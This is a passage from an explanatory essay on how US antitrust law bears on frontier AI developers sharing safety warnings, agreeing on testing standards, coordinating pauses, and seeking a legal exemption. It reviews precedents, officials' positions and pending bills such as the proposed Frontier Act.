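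Antitrust officials monitor even information-sharing that the government might welcome. In April 2026 the antitrust division's acting head, Omeed Assefi, declined to comment on the warnings that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were exchanging about Chinese companies copying their models, but called it "certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

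Sharing can also raise competition concerns when it excludes other firms. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave its members exclusive access to Mythos Preview, a powerful model, to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published by aicentral, cites an analysis arguing that the arrangement might break Section 1. The security argument for limiting access to a dangerous model is strong, but firms without access still have to compete with those that have it. Sematech faced similar criticism when its members got new equipment before other chip makers.

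### Agreeing on a pass mark

A common pass mark is riskier than shared warnings because it can affect which products reach the market. Its effect on competition depends partly on whether members may exceed it. If they agree to give testers at least 20 working days with each model, one of them can still offer 40 and advertise that. If they also agree not to offer more than 20, they are doing roughly what the German car makers did.

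Members could set such a limit without writing it down, by privately assuring one another that they planned to do only the minimum. A consortium could guard against this by publishing each member's actual testing time and forbidding members to discuss plans to exceed the standard.

Companies can also use a pass mark to exclude a competitor. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They argued that plastic was dangerous, and some of them may have believed it. They recruited about 230 people to attend a standards meeting and won the vote by 394 to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that Allied Tube, one of the steel companies, was not immune from antitrust liability.

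Frontier developers could tilt an AI standard in the same way, for instance by requiring a test that only a company with a huge computing budget can afford. aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model clears it. Some of the companies also own stakes in others, which may deepen suspicion. Microsoft holds about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

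### Agreeing to pause

Felstead's discussion of pauses draws on a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it. Other developers would hear about the failure and stop work on similar models. They would all resume once the danger had been investigated and certain safety thresholds had been met.

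Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme. For each version, the table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk and adds the effect on a consortium's power.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Power to stop a member's release |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | The consortium has none |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when any model fails | High, and a court may condemn it outright | The consortium has it on paper |
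| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and all pause when any model fails | Lower, but still real | The auditor has it on paper |
| A law requires the pause | Little or none for obeying the law | The government has it, or a body the law names |

A pause is hard to make both effective and lawful. To trust each other, developers would want firm commitments, notice of failures, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would help a plaintiff prove that the developers had agreed to restrict output.

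The car cases are imperfect precedents for a pause. The car makers allegedly limited competition to do less about pollution, which left the public with less competition and dirtier air. Developers that paused would limit competition to reduce a danger, and they might protect many people who never bought an AI product. Felstead thinks this difference might persuade a court to treat a monitored pause more leniently. Courts are also sometimes reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement outright. But the engineers' case suggests that judges would resist the argument that competition itself is the danger, and a company's lawyers have to advise it before anyone knows how a court would rule.

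OpenAI's charter contains an early version of the problem. It promises that if a careful rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with the rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own without breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act. But it would need the rival's consent to assist it, and the two would then have an agreement that removed OpenAI from the market.

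### The effect on a consortium's autonomy

A consortium's lawyers will usually prefer that it advise on safety and let each member decide on its own releases. This lowers the legal risk because the members make no agreement about output, but it also leaves the consortium unable to stop a release. The Frontier Model Forum works this way. Competition law isn't the only reason, but it gives members a respectable argument against letting the forum do more than advise.

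An illegal agreement wouldn't give the consortium reliable power over its members either, because American courts can refuse to enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law. A member that had lost its deposit by releasing a model early could sue to get the money back, arguing that the contract was void. American authorities, like the regulators who spared Daimler a fine, also offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess, so a developer that regretted a secret pause could report it and leave its rivals to face the penalties.

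A narrower contract might survive a challenge under competition law. Each developer could promise the tester to hold back its own model if that model failed, with no duty to pause when a rival's model failed. This would address Felstead's main objection to the shared auditor, which is that one firm's failure suppresses another firm's output. A plaintiff could still argue that the developers signed only because they knew the others would, making the separate contracts one agreement. To reduce that risk, the tester could offer the contract to every developer and let each decide without consulting the others.

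This would give the tester real power over members that signed. But a developer might have to hold back its model while competitors kept selling theirs, and the developers most likely to fail the tests would have the least reason to sign.

### The dispute over an exemption

In his essay of 12 September 2026, which called on developers to slow down, Dario Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argues for coordination because a developer that slows down alone mostly changes who is in the lead. Anthropic has also complained for some time that competition law is unclear.

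Three days later OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company saw no need for a waiver. He compared the three companies' safety talks to cooperation between airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The talks were already under way, which supports his point, at least for conversations. But they seem to have been about safety cooperation, not a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

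OpenAI may find its position harder to maintain if it wants more than talks. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that at the end of November Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, and for developers to prove their safeguards before going further. Developers that privately agreed to such limits would be restricting what they make.

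Ferguson was suspicious of the request for a waiver. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry" to protect their position, and that this sounded like "moat digging". He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He had opposed the withdrawal of the collaboration guidelines, so he is evidently not hostile to cooperation between competitors in general. He worries about the combination because rules can keep new firms out while an exemption lets established firms stop competing with each other.

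Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who called the leading developers a cartel, also opposes letting them write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver." The steel conduit case shows that his fear is reasonable. His objection applies most to a waiver for writing standards and much less to one for sharing urgent warnings, especially if smaller developers receive the warnings too.

Several former officials think the companies already have the freedom they need to work together on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

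The two sides are partly arguing about different things. If Amodei wants a waiver only for conversations about hazards, Kanter is probably right that he hardly needs one. Developers would need legal protection to agree on a slower pace, but Ferguson's objection is much stronger in that case. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

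It is also unclear how much the law has held developers back. Felstead suggests that antitrust worries may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025, but both also had trade secrets to protect. Woodward said in mid-September that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting and that none had asked for one. A company might avoid asking because it fears the answer, though one that urgently wanted to cooperate would presumably ask anyway.

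The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries had long used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another feared that if officials began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh many other social goals too.

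### Bills before Congress

Felstead offers Congress two models. It could amend the 1993 Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. Or it could copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. The second is easier to draft and less open to abuse, but it would protect only the exchange of information and assistance.

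Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption of this second kind, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption will survive in the final bill. Ya Libnan's article, published on 2 December, reports no new laws since Amodei's first essay.

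Even if the exemption passes, it probably wouldn't let a consortium stop a release, because it covers sharing information and not agreements about products. It also wouldn't bind other countries' authorities, so developers that paused together could still face action from the European Commission. The Commission's competition chief argued in September that competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

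A legal duty to pause would avoid most of the American antitrust problem, because a company that obeys an order isn't conspiring with its rivals. The proposed Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when faced with an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also let a new official license independent organisations to assess developers. A consortium's tester might seek such a licence, and its findings could then lead to a suspension without the members' agreement.

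OpenAI supports the bill. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called for the government to have power to block both training and releases. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance far more easily than companies that make many small models. Exempting models below the frontier, as Hassabis's proposal does, would reduce that burden. But some safety advocates worry about small models too, since users can download them and remove their safeguards.
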